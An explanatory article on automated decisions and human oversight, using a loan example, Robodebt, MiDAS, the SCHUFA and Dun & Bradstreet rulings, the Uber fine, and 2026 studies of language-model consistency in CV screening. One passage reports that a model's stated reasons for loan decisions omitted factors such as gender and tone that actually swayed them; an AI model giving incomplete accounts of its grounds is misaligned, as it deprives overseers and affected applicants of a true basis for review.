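# Automated decisions by AI and human oversight in data governance

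## What does it mean for a decision to be made without human review?

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software to make decisions. Banks use it to approve or refuse credit, employers to sort job applicants, and public bodies to decide who qualifies for a benefit. Some of this software uses artificial intelligence (AI), such as a model that has learned from past loans which borrowers are likely to repay, while other software only applies rules written by a programmer. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, treats both kinds as ADM.

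Much ADM is trivial, like a music service's choice of the next song. A consequential decision has a legal or similarly serious effect on a person, such as the loss of income, credit, care or a benefit. Legislators tend to define consequential decisions by listing the areas of life they affect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, a summary of a bill the state passed in 2026, covers decisions on a person's access to, eligibility for or compensation in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services.

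The question of whether a person reviewed an automated decision often has no yes-or-no answer, because people can enter the process at very different points. A manager may have approved the system two years ago, a clerk may have clicked "confirm" this morning, and a complaints officer may read the file next month. Which of them counts as a reviewer depends on who had the right to decide what, which is a matter of data governance.

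### Data governance and its two kinds of decision

DAMA International, the professional association of data managers, defines data governance in its Body of Knowledge as the exercise of authority and control over the management of data assets, through planning, monitoring and enforcement. *DMBoK Figure 14 Context Diagram* (2023), published by the association's Rocky Mountain chapter (DAMA-RMC), reproduces this definition and also states that every organisation makes decisions about its data, whether or not it has a formal programme for doing so. Governance differs from data management, which is the daily work of collecting, storing and using data. For example, deciding who may set the standard for an accurate customer record is part of governance, while checking records against that standard is part of management.

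*Data governance* (Abraham, Schneider and vom Brocke, 2019), a review of the research literature, starts from the same notion of authority and control and adds the purpose of raising the value of data while limiting its costs and risks. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026), the review makes the older definition more precise by framing it in terms of decision rights and accountability, specifically who may value, create, use and control data, and who answers for the result. In short, data governance is the rules, decision rights and accountability that determine who may do what with data, in an organisation or under law.

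Organisations use data to make decisions about people, and an AI model can now make or shape those decisions. Software can also take over decisions about the data itself, such as who may see, change, keep or delete a record. Even a routine decision about data can determine the decision about a person before anyone opens the case. If a matching program merges an applicant's record with that of a namesake who went bankrupt, the lender's model will give her a bad score, and the staff who rely on that score may still be following the lender's procedures correctly.

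Automated systems also create data. A model that estimates how likely someone is to default produces new information about that person, which she never supplied and no clerk collected. The classical definitions focus on assets that an organisation can inventory, with an owner and a location. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore extend the definition to information that systems infer, generate, remember and act upon. This extension is their own proposal and not yet an industry standard, but anyone who governs automated decisions needs something like it, because the score often determines the outcome.

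### Four steps from data to effect

Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish four successive steps that everyday speech groups together as a "decision". A prediction estimates something unknown, such as the chance that a borrower will default. A recommendation proposes a course of action, such as refusing the loan. The decision adopts one course of action. Execution carries it out, for example by recording the refusal on file and sending it to the applicant.

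Turning a prediction into a recommendation requires a choice that a model cannot derive from the data. If an applicant has a 14 per cent chance of default, whether to refuse the loan depends on how much risk the lender will accept and at what interest rate. Someone has to set those terms, and may have done so long before the application. The process still involves human judgement, in the choice of cut-off, but that judgement was about borrowers in general rather than this applicant.

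Dividing the work in this way predates current AI. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four functions that designers can automate separately, each to any degree from fully manual to fully automatic: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. Their scheme treats recommending and deciding as one function. For consequential decisions it helps to separate them, because the step in dispute is the one where a person adopts or rejects a proposal. The first function also matters, because a reviewer who reads only what the software has gathered sees only what someone or something has already selected for her. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so an officer who receives a proposal is doing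 a different job from one who receives an application.

Darapaneni and colleagues describe a separate check for each step. They ask whether a prediction is accurate and fair, and whether a recommendation rests on permissible grounds. For a decision, they ask whether the person who adopted the recommendation exercised "a judgement or a reflex", and whether she could actually have departed from it. For execution, they ask about authority and whether anyone can undo the result.

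### One loan application, four arrangements

Suppose a self-employed translator asks to borrow €15,000 from a bank. Her credit file shows two missed payments from three years ago, and she encloses a letter explaining that she was in hospital at the time. The bank could handle her application in four ways, which differ in who performs each step.

| Arrangement | Prediction | Recommendation | Decision | Execution |
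|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides alone | Officer | Officer | Officer | Officer |
| A person decides with a score | Software | Officer | Officer | Officer |
| The system decides and a person approves | Software | Software | Software, unless the officer overrides | Software, after the officer's click |
| The system decides and acts | Software | Software | Software | Software |

When a loan officer decides alone, she reads the letter and checks its dates against the bank statements. She may conclude that the missed payments are a poor guide to future repayment and approve the loan. A colleague might read the same papers and refuse, or might simply dislike self-employed people. Human judgement allows the officer to consider the letter, but it also exposes the decision to her inconsistencies and prejudices.

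The second arrangement uses a decision-support system, which gives a score or a recommendation and formally leaves the final decision to a person. Here the model gives a 14 per cent chance of default. It has no field for hospital letters, but the officer has the letter and can weigh it against the score. However, she no longer assesses the case from scratch. The EDPS points out that the output of such a system already contains intermediate choices about which data matter and what to infer from them. In this case, one of those choices was to count missed payments without considering the reasons for them.

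In the third case, the bank has a rule that turns any risk above 10 per cent into a refusal. The officer sees the word "refuse" and can confirm it or override it, which means departing from the system's output. Whether a human has reviewed the decision depends on what she does before she clicks. The bank's log shows the same entry whether she opens the letter, weighs it and still refuses, or refuses without opening it.

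In the last arrangement the software applies the cut-off, writes the refusal to the file and emails the translator. Nobody reads her letter unless she complains. The bank has allowed the software to act on data as well as see it, and Darapaneni and colleagues think traditional governance is poorly equipped for this further permission. Access control determines who may see data, and they use the term "action control" for deciding what a system may do with data it has seen. Action control matters even more for AI agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal and carry them out through software tools.

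Only the last of the four is plainly a decision without human review. The third may also be one, depending on the officer. Data protection law regulates cases with no meaningful human involvement, but the Colorado General Assembly chose a wider test. It asked whether the technology serves to "materially influence" a consequential decision, which can cover the officer with a score.

### In the loop, on the loop, over the loop

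Engineers and regulators use shorthand terms for a person's role in automated decisions. A human in the loop approves each decision. A human on the loop monitors the system as it runs and intervenes in exceptional cases. A human over the loop sets the objectives and reviews the results in aggregate.

The bank's third arrangement puts the officer in the loop. The fourth could put a person on the loop or over it. If the software refuses and pays out loans on its own while an officer watches a screen of flagged cases, the officer is on the loop. A person then reads the translator's file only if it is flagged, and two old missed payments probably will not be enough to flag it. If instead a credit committee sets the 10 per cent cut-off and meets each quarter to study default and refusal rates, the committee is over the loop and sees the translator's case only as a small part of those rates.

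Darapaneni and colleagues describe a typical failure for each position. Approving every case gives the strongest control but the slowest service, and reviewers start rubber-stamping when volume is high. Monitoring keeps the speed but requires people to stay vigilant, which they find hard to sustain. Aggregate review can handle any volume but detects harm to individuals late. Banks and welfare agencies can therefore combine the positions according to the stakes, for instance by sending loans above a certain value to an officer and leaving the rest to the software. When a person is on or over the loop, most individual decisions still go through without human review, however many staff watch the system.

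The timing of the review also matters. The EDPS regards oversight of the live system as the most consequential kind, because an operator can still step in before the output takes effect. A reviewer who reads the translator's letter only after she complains may reverse the refusal, but she may already have lost the flat or the contract she wanted the money for.

### Judgement, oversight and the reviewer who cannot change anything

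Human judgement and human oversight are different activities, and a process can have either without the other. Judgement means that a person forms her own view of a case from the evidence. Oversight means that a person monitors a system, assesses its outputs and can change or stop them. The officer who decides alone exercises judgement without overseeing a system, while the credit committee oversees the model without judging individual applicants. The officer in the third arrangement is supposed to do both quickly and at the same time.

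The EDPS calls oversight meaningful when it improves the decisions and is more than a procedural formality. For human involvement in a single case to be meaningful, the person assigned to check the system's output must examine the case and have the authority, knowledge and time to change the outcome. California's privacy rules are similar. According to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*, human involvement under these rules requires someone who can interpret the output, considers it alongside other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision.

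A reviewer can have full formal authority over a decision and still not review it meaningfully. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, each with its own level of support. Client advisers had the authority to override the category. According to the EDPS, however, they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a system compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices and, according to the EDPS, understood that they could change the outcome, but performance targets rewarded volume and many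 employees passed notices on without proper review.

From 2017, officers at Durham Constabulary in England used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which rated suspects as low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. The officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation. The EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool and treats this as a classic case of deference to a machine. Agreement alone cannot establish deference, however, because an officer who studies the file may reach the same conclusion as the tool. Distinguishing the two would require knowing what the officers would have decided without the rating, or how they behaved when it was wrong.

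People further from individual cases, such as advisers, can be just as powerless. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

The central difficulty with human review, as these cases suggest, is that a person can still approve each decision without forming an independent view of the case. The EDPS argues that if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, and it cites the term "quasi-automation" for this arrangement. It does not class every decision-support system as ADM, but where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it advises the organisation to presume that the system makes decisions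 on its own and treat it accordingly.

Human review can be lost simply because the reviewer has too many cases. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a lender where one person reviews about 300 proposals a day from an AI agent that services loans. Over eight hours without a break, that leaves 96 seconds per borrower, barely enough to read a hospital letter and check its dates against the bank statements.

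A lender might reply that it gave up its officers' judgement on purpose because its model predicts repayment better than they did. That can be reasonable, but the lender has then chosen the fourth arrangement, with people over the loop, and should check its model accordingly. The officer no longer exercises judgement, so the lender cannot count the officer's click as a safeguard for the translator.

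## How does AI differ from earlier software in making decisions?

A loan officer's screen may show "refuse" because a program applied a rule that someone wrote, used a formula fitted to past loans, or had a large language model read the file. A large language model is an AI system that has learned from vast amounts of text and can handle ordinary documents. The result looks the same in each case, but these systems leave different choices to people, so a reviewer or a court has different things to examine afterwards.

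| System | What people settle beforehand | What the software settles in the case | How to trace an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based software | The rule | Whether the facts on file meet the rule | Find the condition that applied |
| Machine-learned classifier | The target, the training data and the threshold | The score | Recompute the score, though its reasons may be hard to put into words |
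| Large language model | The model, the instructions and the documents it receives | Which evidence counts, and for how much | Read the input and the model's stated reasons, which may be incomplete |

Suppose the translator's bank also wants to stop criminals from moving stolen money through its accounts. The translator receives €9,000 from a new client abroad and sends most of it to the tax office and a subcontractor the same day. Each kind of system would handle this differently.

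### Rules that people wrote

A fraud analyst might write a rule that blocks any account that receives more than €5,000 from a first-time foreign payer and sends out most of it within 24 hours. This rule would block the translator's account. If she complains, the bank can tell her which condition she met, and she can answer that freelancers with foreign clients often meet it. The same facts always produce the same result. All the human judgement went into drafting the rule, and that judgement covers only the situations the analyst thought of.

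*What is ADM?*, draft guidance updated in March 2026 by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists consistency as a benefit of automated decisions because fixed criteria reduce the variation between human decision-makers.

Fixed criteria work badly for unusual cases. The EDPS warns organisations not to assume that a system will refer such cases to a person. Even software that detects high uncertainty may continue unless its designers have built in a way to stop and alert someone. The analyst's rule does not measure uncertainty, so it blocks the translator just as it would block a money launderer.

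### Rules fitted to past data

A classifier sorts cases into groups, here honest and fraudulent accounts. To build one by machine learning, the bank supplies thousands of old accounts, each labeled honest or fraudulent, and a training procedure finds the combination of features that best separates the two groups. The model gives the translator's account a fraud probability of 0.7 because about 70% of similar old accounts were fraudulent. Nobody wrote a rule that a new foreign payer and a quick transfer add up to that probability.

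People still make the choices that shape this number. They first have to choose what the model will predict, and it has to be something the bank has on record. If the bank labels every account its investigators closed as fraudulent, the model learns to predict closures, which are not quite the same as fraud. If the investigators used to look harder at customers with foreign clients, the data will contain more closures of those customers' accounts, and the model will reproduce the suspicion. The ICO warns of this effect, and adds that a pattern that holds for a large part of the population may not hold for an individual.

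The bank must then choose a threshold, the score above which it blocks an account. There is a standard way to derive one. Let p be the estimated probability of fraud, C_block the cost of blocking an honest customer, and C_miss the cost of missing a fraud, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_block. Leaving the account open is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Blocking is the cheaper option when the first product is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

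p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

If a wrongful block is four times as bad as a missed fraud, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5. The translator's score is 0.7, so the bank leaves her account open under the first assumption and blocks it under the second, although the model and the evidence are the same.

The formula can also be used to find the value judgement implied by an existing threshold. The bank's lending rule refused any applicant whose default risk was above 10 per cent. That threshold is right only if one default is nine times as bad as turning away one borrower who would have repaid. The bank's managers may believe this, or they may have picked 10 per cent because it was a round number and made the same value judgement without noticing.

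The bank sets C_block, the cost it assigns to a wrongful block, once for all customers. But a wrongful block can make one customer miss her rent, while another who has a second account loses an afternoon. If the bank counts only its own losses, such as call-centre time and departing customers, C_block leaves out the missed rent entirely.

The arithmetic depends on the score being a true probability, so that about 80 in 100 accounts scoring near 0.8 are fraudulent. If only 60 are, a threshold of 0.8 blocks far more honest customers than the bank agreed to, and the bank cannot detect the error from any single case.

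### Loose instructions and free reading

A bank can give a language model the account history, the translator's messages and her invoice, and instruct it to block the account if the activity looks suspicious and has no reasonable explanation. Neither the rule nor the classifier has a field for the invoice, but the model can take it into account, as the loan officer could with the hospital letter.

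However, nobody has decided how much an invoice should count against a fast transfer. The bank chose the model, the wording of the instruction and the documents, but the words "suspicious" and "reasonable" do not specify how to weigh the evidence. A manager who gives a new employee an instruction like this can later ask him how he understands it and correct him, and he will probably apply the correction the next day. A bank can also rewrite the model's instruction, but it learns how the model applies the new wording only by running cases through it.

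Organisations can limit an AI model's freedom in making decisions. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026), AI models screened CVs against seven fixed criteria, including required skills, experience and education. The model chose a level for each criterion, and a human-written formula converted the levels into a score from 0 to 100. This design is partly rule-based, so an auditor can see which criterion led to a candidate's rejection, but the level chosen for that criterion still depends on how the model interprets the CV.

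A language model can also answer the same question about the same file differently from one run to the next, because it generates text piece by piece, picking each piece partly at random from likely continuations. Developers can often reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature, but Ul Haq and colleagues found that the reasoning models they tested accepted only the default value.

### Is AI the first technology to decide by itself?

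The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that AI is the first technology that can make decisions and create ideas by itself. With earlier technologies, people made the choices, such as where to drop a bomb or what to print on a printing press. One of his main examples is Facebook in Myanmar in 2016 and 2017. The company wanted its algorithms to increase user engagement. The algorithms learned by trial and error that outrage increased engagement, so they promoted it, though no manager had ordered them to.

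Whether the claim is true depends on what "decide" means. If it means settling an outcome without a person examining the case, much simpler software did that years earlier, and two welfare agencies left detailed records of it.

Australia's Robodebt scheme used arithmetic to calculate welfare debts, and staff passed on the debt notices they were supposed to validate. The Federal Court of Australia described the method in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The government took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period to get an assumed fortnightly income, and compared this with what the person had reported to the welfare agency. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why. If the person did not, the agency determined that they owed a debt and could take the money from their later benefits, tax refund or bank account.

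A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. The software averages her A$13,000 over 26 fortnights, which gives A$500 a fortnight, and so counts A$500 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. The same court, summarising an earlier judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), said that this flaw should have been obvious to the ministers and senior officials in charge, since many people on benefits do casual, part-time or intermittent work.

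Between about July 2015 and November 2019, the government unlawfully claimed that about 433,000 people owed it at least A$1.763 billion, and it recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In June 2026 the court approved a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million, in addition to A$112 million from 2021.

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who said Robodebt was "not technically an AI system". Officials nevertheless spoke of it as making decisions. In the Commonwealth Ombudsman's (2017) investigation of the scheme's online system, the Online Compliance Intervention (OCI), the acting Ombudsman referred to "decisions made by the OCI". His office's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) adds that the method of calculating a debt had not changed, but the information used in it had. This matters for data governance because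 reliable arithmetic applied to an assumed income produced a false debt.

From October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a similar system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to find and punish benefit fraud. The US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit described it in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), taking the claimants' account as true, as courts do at that early stage of a case. MiDAS also averaged earnings, in this case over a quarter, so a claimant who truthfully reported a week without income could appear to have lied. The system sent her a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer checked, and allowed ten days for a reply. If she missed the deadline, she could be found guilty of fraud without anyone having looked at her case.

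The state later reviewed these findings. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) reports that 85 per cent of the 40,195 fraud findings MiDAS made alone were wrong. The more commonly quoted figure, 93 per cent, comes from an earlier review of 22,427 such cases. Staff played some part in a further 22,589 cases, and 44 per cent of those findings were also wrong, so many false accusations stood despite human involvement. The gap between 85 and 44 per cent does not measure what the staff contributed, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of case.

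Harari is therefore wrong to say "first" if deciding only means settling an outcome. He has a better case if it means settling an outcome on grounds that no person chose. In Robodebt, officials chose the rule and the software only applied it. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme, quoted in the 2026 judgment, found that government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and that the proposal to cabinet then avoided mentioning it. By Harari's account, Facebook's managers chose a goal but not the means of reaching it.

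Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They regard AI as a tool that people can and should control, and they expect it to spread slowly through high-stakes work. Part of their evidence is a list of about 50 systems that make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour. Nearly all of these used decades-old statistical methods, such as regression, with a small number of hand-picked variables, so they were much simpler than talk of machines that decide would suggest.

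That evidence covers systems organisations had already adopted, and adoption has since changed. Ul Haq and colleagues report that companies increasingly use AI, often language models, to screen and shortlist job candidates. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about control has dated less. An organisation has to connect a model to its files and let its answers take effect, and it can withdraw that permission. Facebook could have changed the goal. This control makes people responsible for the arrangement, but it does not let them see each case, and the student with the false debt was hurt because people could not see the individual case.

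Both sides can accept that software has been deciding cases for years and that language models do so on grounds nobody specified. They disagree about whether deciding on unspecified grounds makes AI an actor in its own right or a tool that is harder to supervise. The answer matters little for governing loan or benefit decisions, because in either case someone authorised the system and someone has to be able to find out why it refused an application.

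### What is new about decisions by AI

AI can automate a wider range of decisions than earlier software. Robodebt could only automate a question that officials had turned into arithmetic, and it averaged income partly to make irregular earnings fit the calculation. A language model can work directly from payslips, letters, medical notes and phone transcripts, so agencies and employers can now automate work they once kept for people because it involved reading. The same general-purpose model can screen CVs and sort insurance claims. AI agents can also gather the evidence and act on the result.

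A welfare officer who reads a file uses discretion to decide that one document is more convincing than another. Under Robodebt no one exercised that discretion, and the harm came from its absence. A language model does something that looks much like it. This could have helped the student if the model had considered her dismissal letter, which would have explained the missing income, but it could also have hurt her if the model had given weight to something that should not matter.

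Older software, like AI, can be opaque to the people it affects. According to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, the people Robodebt pursued received no insight into how the agency had calculated the amounts. This was the agency's choice, since it could have printed the formula on the notice, and any accountant would have seen the problem. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended that where government automates decisions, it should explain the process in plain language and make its business rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

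Publishing a language model's instructions reveals less about its decisions than publishing the rules of earlier software. An expert who reads the instruction "block the account if the activity looks suspicious" learns almost nothing about how the model will treat an invoice. The model can explain its decision, but the explanation may omit factors that affected it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for these unmentioned factors. In one test, the search ran five times on loan approvals by Gemma-3-12b-it, a fairly small model from Google. It found an effect of gender in all five runs, effects of English proficiency and formal tone in four, and an effect of minority ethnicity in two. Results from one small model can't represent all models, and a single run of the search can miss effects. Still, a lender that read only this model's explanations would not have known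 that the tone of a letter could affect the decision.

Scale is the least new of these features. Robodebt reached 433,000 people with a simple formula, and the ICO's warning that errors in automated processes can spread quickly applies to any software. AI has made it cheap to process cases that a person used to have to read. In tests by Ul Haq and colleagues, a specialised model called JEV screened 1,000 CVs in about five minutes for 14 US cents. Two general-purpose language models took two to three hours, and the more expensive one cost a little over nine dollars. No employer could get people to read 1,000 CVs for that, so cost no longer limits how many applicants an employer can reject based on a reading of their CVs.

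### How consistent are language models?

Rule-based software treats like cases alike, even when its decisions are bad. Whether a language model does the same has to be measured, and several studies from 2026 have tried to do so.

The CV study comes closest to a real consequential decision. Ul Haq and colleagues gave each model the same 572 CVs, for 11 jobs, seven times without changing anything. They averaged the scores to find the five best candidates for each job, then counted how many of those candidates fell outside the top five in a single run. The share was 18.3 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and 29.6 per cent for the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. In an average run, about ten of the 55 top candidates in the first case and 16 in the second lost their place for reasons unrelated to their CVs. Some of this movement came from ties, because both models gave coarse scores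 that left many candidates level at the cut-off.

Most of this was not visible in the averages. GPT-6.1 Sol changed its verdict of "fit" or "not fit" in only 1.7 per cent of cases, but a shortlist depends on small differences near the cut-off, where a slight variation changes who gets an interview.

The same random variation between runs makes discrimination harder to detect. To test for bias, the researchers added a line to each CV stating the candidate's gender, ethnicity or origin, or giving a name that suggested it. With GPT-6 Luna, 29.6 per cent of candidates dropped off the shortlist when nothing had changed, and between 24.5 and 50 per cent dropped off when a line was added, depending on the line. An employer who ran such a test only once could mistake random variation for bias, or dismiss real bias as random variation.

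Ul Haq and colleagues also tested two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. With one, JEV, only 2.9 per cent of reference candidates lost their place in a repeat run. The other, Laya, gave identical results every time. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports similar consistency in five such models that received the same 50 comparisons twice. Four made the same choice every time, and the fifth did so in 96 per cent of cases. Those comparisons came from a benchmark for judging AI answers, so they are better evidence about the technology than about decisions on people.

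Laya's results were perfectly repeatable but of little use. On a second set of CVs, labelled by who suited the job, it ranked a suitable candidate above an unsuitable one about 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Adding a single line about the candidate also pushed 12 to 24 per cent of its shortlisted candidates off the list. The other three models scored only 63 to 65 per cent on the ranking test, so accuracy is a bigger concern for employers than consistency. These results all come from English CVs and a modest number of jobs, and may not apply to loans or benefits.

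Outside hiring, the evidence is mixed. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put moral questions about healthcare cases to 19 model configurations, ten times under each condition. The typical model gave its most common answer in 63 to 84 per cent of trials, depending on the question. The study calls this quite uniform, which is fair in comparison with random answers on a five- or seven-point scale. But a different answer in roughly one in six to one in three trials is a lot for a patient who gets only one answer, though many of those answers may have been just one point away on the scale.

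*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) found more consistency. It gave models each of several risk decisions 30 times, and most models' choices stayed at the same or a closely neighbouring level of risk. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), which covered 26 models from four vendors, found that consistency differed substantially between models. It also describes how a model can reverse its decision when its input includes its own previous output. This situation arises in an appeal if the bank sends the file, including the first refusal, back to the same model.

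These studies disagree less than they seem to. Models give more consistent results when the choice is between broad categories or the case is clear, and less consistent results when many cases fall close to a cutoff. Consequential decisions often involve a cutoff because places, money and time are limited. An organisation can run each case several times and average the scores, as Ul Haq and colleagues did to obtain their reference shortlists, but this costs several times as much. If it runs each case only once, the officer who receives the output cannot tell whether a second run would repeat the translator's refusal.

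## What human involvement does the law require?

The translator's bank can show that an officer confirmed the refusal of her loan. Under European data protection law, her rights depend on what the officer did before confirming it. If he examined the file and could have approved the loan, the bank made a human decision with the help of software. If he only passed on the system's answer, the refusal counts as solely automated, and the translator can demand that a person review it.

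Data protection law imposes duties on organisations when no person is involved in a decision. Some other laws require organisations to put a person in charge of certain systems, regardless of how much the software decides. The EU's AI Act is the main example. A bank that uses AI to score borrowers will eventually have to comply with both kinds of law.

### When is a decision solely automated?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. A decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in making it.

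The Article 29 Working Party, the joint body of European regulators until 2018, wrote in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and has to consider all the relevant data. This rules out a literal reading of "solely", under which the article would cover only processes that nobody touches and a company could escape it by paying someone to press a button.

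Article 22 allows solely automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Stricter conditions apply to special category data, which includes information on health, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation. A company may base these decisions on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and in both cases it must protect the person's rights.

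A company that relies on contract or consent for an automated decision must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

Human intervention in this sense differs from the human involvement in the threshold test, which comes before the decision and takes it outside Article 22. Intervention comes afterwards, when someone asks for it, and the decision remains an automated one. A bank that refuses the translator automatically and has an officer reread her file when she complains has provided intervention without turning the original refusal into a human decision.

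Companies and regulators disagree most about the word "necessary" in the contract exception. An online lender can argue that customers expect an answer in seconds and that no loan officer could decide that quickly. The Working Party said automation is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists, but it accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need software to make a shortlist.

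The European Commission wants to settle this in favour of companies. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend several digital laws. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the proposal would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also state that a company may decide by automated means alone even where a human could have decided. In August 2026 this was still a proposal, so the existing Article 22 applied. The EU has adopted a separate omnibus law on AI, which changed the dates of the AI Act but did not change Article 22.

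### A score can be the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to meet their payment obligations and supplies the scores to banks. A woman known in the court papers as OQ could not get a loan after a bank received her score. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the weights of the individual factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

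If SCHUFA was right, OQ had nobody to turn to. The agency knew how it had calculated the score but had made no decision, while the bank had made the decision without knowing how the score was calculated. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap in December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans to people with poor scores.

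The judgment also treats Article 22 as a prohibition, which binds companies even if nobody invokes it. This matters because people often do not know that software decided their case. PPC Land reports that nearly two in five residents surveyed by the Dutch regulator did not know they had a right to human intervention.

The Court did not define "strongly". Suppose an outside agency calculated the translator's 14 per cent risk. If the bank refuses everyone above 10 per cent, the agency has in law made the decision. If the officer weighs the score against the hospital letter and sometimes approves such applicants, the agency probably has not. The agency's duties therefore depend on how its customers use its scores, which it may know little about. The agency can correct a score but cannot grant the loan, so the translator may win her case against it and still need the bank to reconsider.

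Regulators and courts have since taken further action against automated scoring. According to PPC Land, an Austrian decision in September 2025 found automated credit indicators unlawful under Article 22, and two months later a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

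### What counts as an explanation

A person can hardly contest a score without knowing what went into it. The GDPR gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found the customer's finances too weak. The firm that ran the check would not explain the check properly, citing trade secrecy.

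The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. A complicated formula does not meet this standard, nor does a detailed account of every step in the calculation. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The bank could tell the translator, for example, that without the two missed payments her estimated risk would have been 7 per cent and it would have approved the loan. She would then know to focus her argument on the hospital letter.

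If a company claims that information is a trade secret, it must give the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to know.

The words "actually applied" pose a difficulty for a bank that uses a language model to read files. The model's stated reasons may omit factors that affected its answer, so a bank that forwards them cannot be confident that they describe the principles the model applied. The bank could instead rerun the file without the missed payments to see whether the answer changes, but it would have to do this several times because the answer may also change by chance.

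### The Uber fine

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for using software to suspend drivers' accounts, the largest penalty yet for automated decisions. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, CNIL, the case began in France in 2020, when a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

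The authority examined two kinds of suspension between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers flagged for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently blocked drivers with low customer ratings. Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that the suspected fraud included taking needless detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. The authority found that no human intervened in these decisions. It considered their effect significant because blocked drivers cannot earn anything through the platform. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

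Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that no account suspended for that reason was permanently closed without human review. It called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only low ratings in a single year, so it excludes drivers whom the software suspended for suspected fraud. In a statement quoted in Associated Press' *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026), Uber also said it had discontinued the policies years ago.

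The dispute over permanent deactivation is factual, and the appeal may resolve it. The fraud suspensions raise the legal question of whether a short interruption is "similarly significant". A short suspension matters more to a driver who needs this week's fares to pay this week's rent than to one who drives only on Saturdays. Uber's argument that the suspensions were brief does not address the finding that nobody looked at the case before the software cut off the driver's income.

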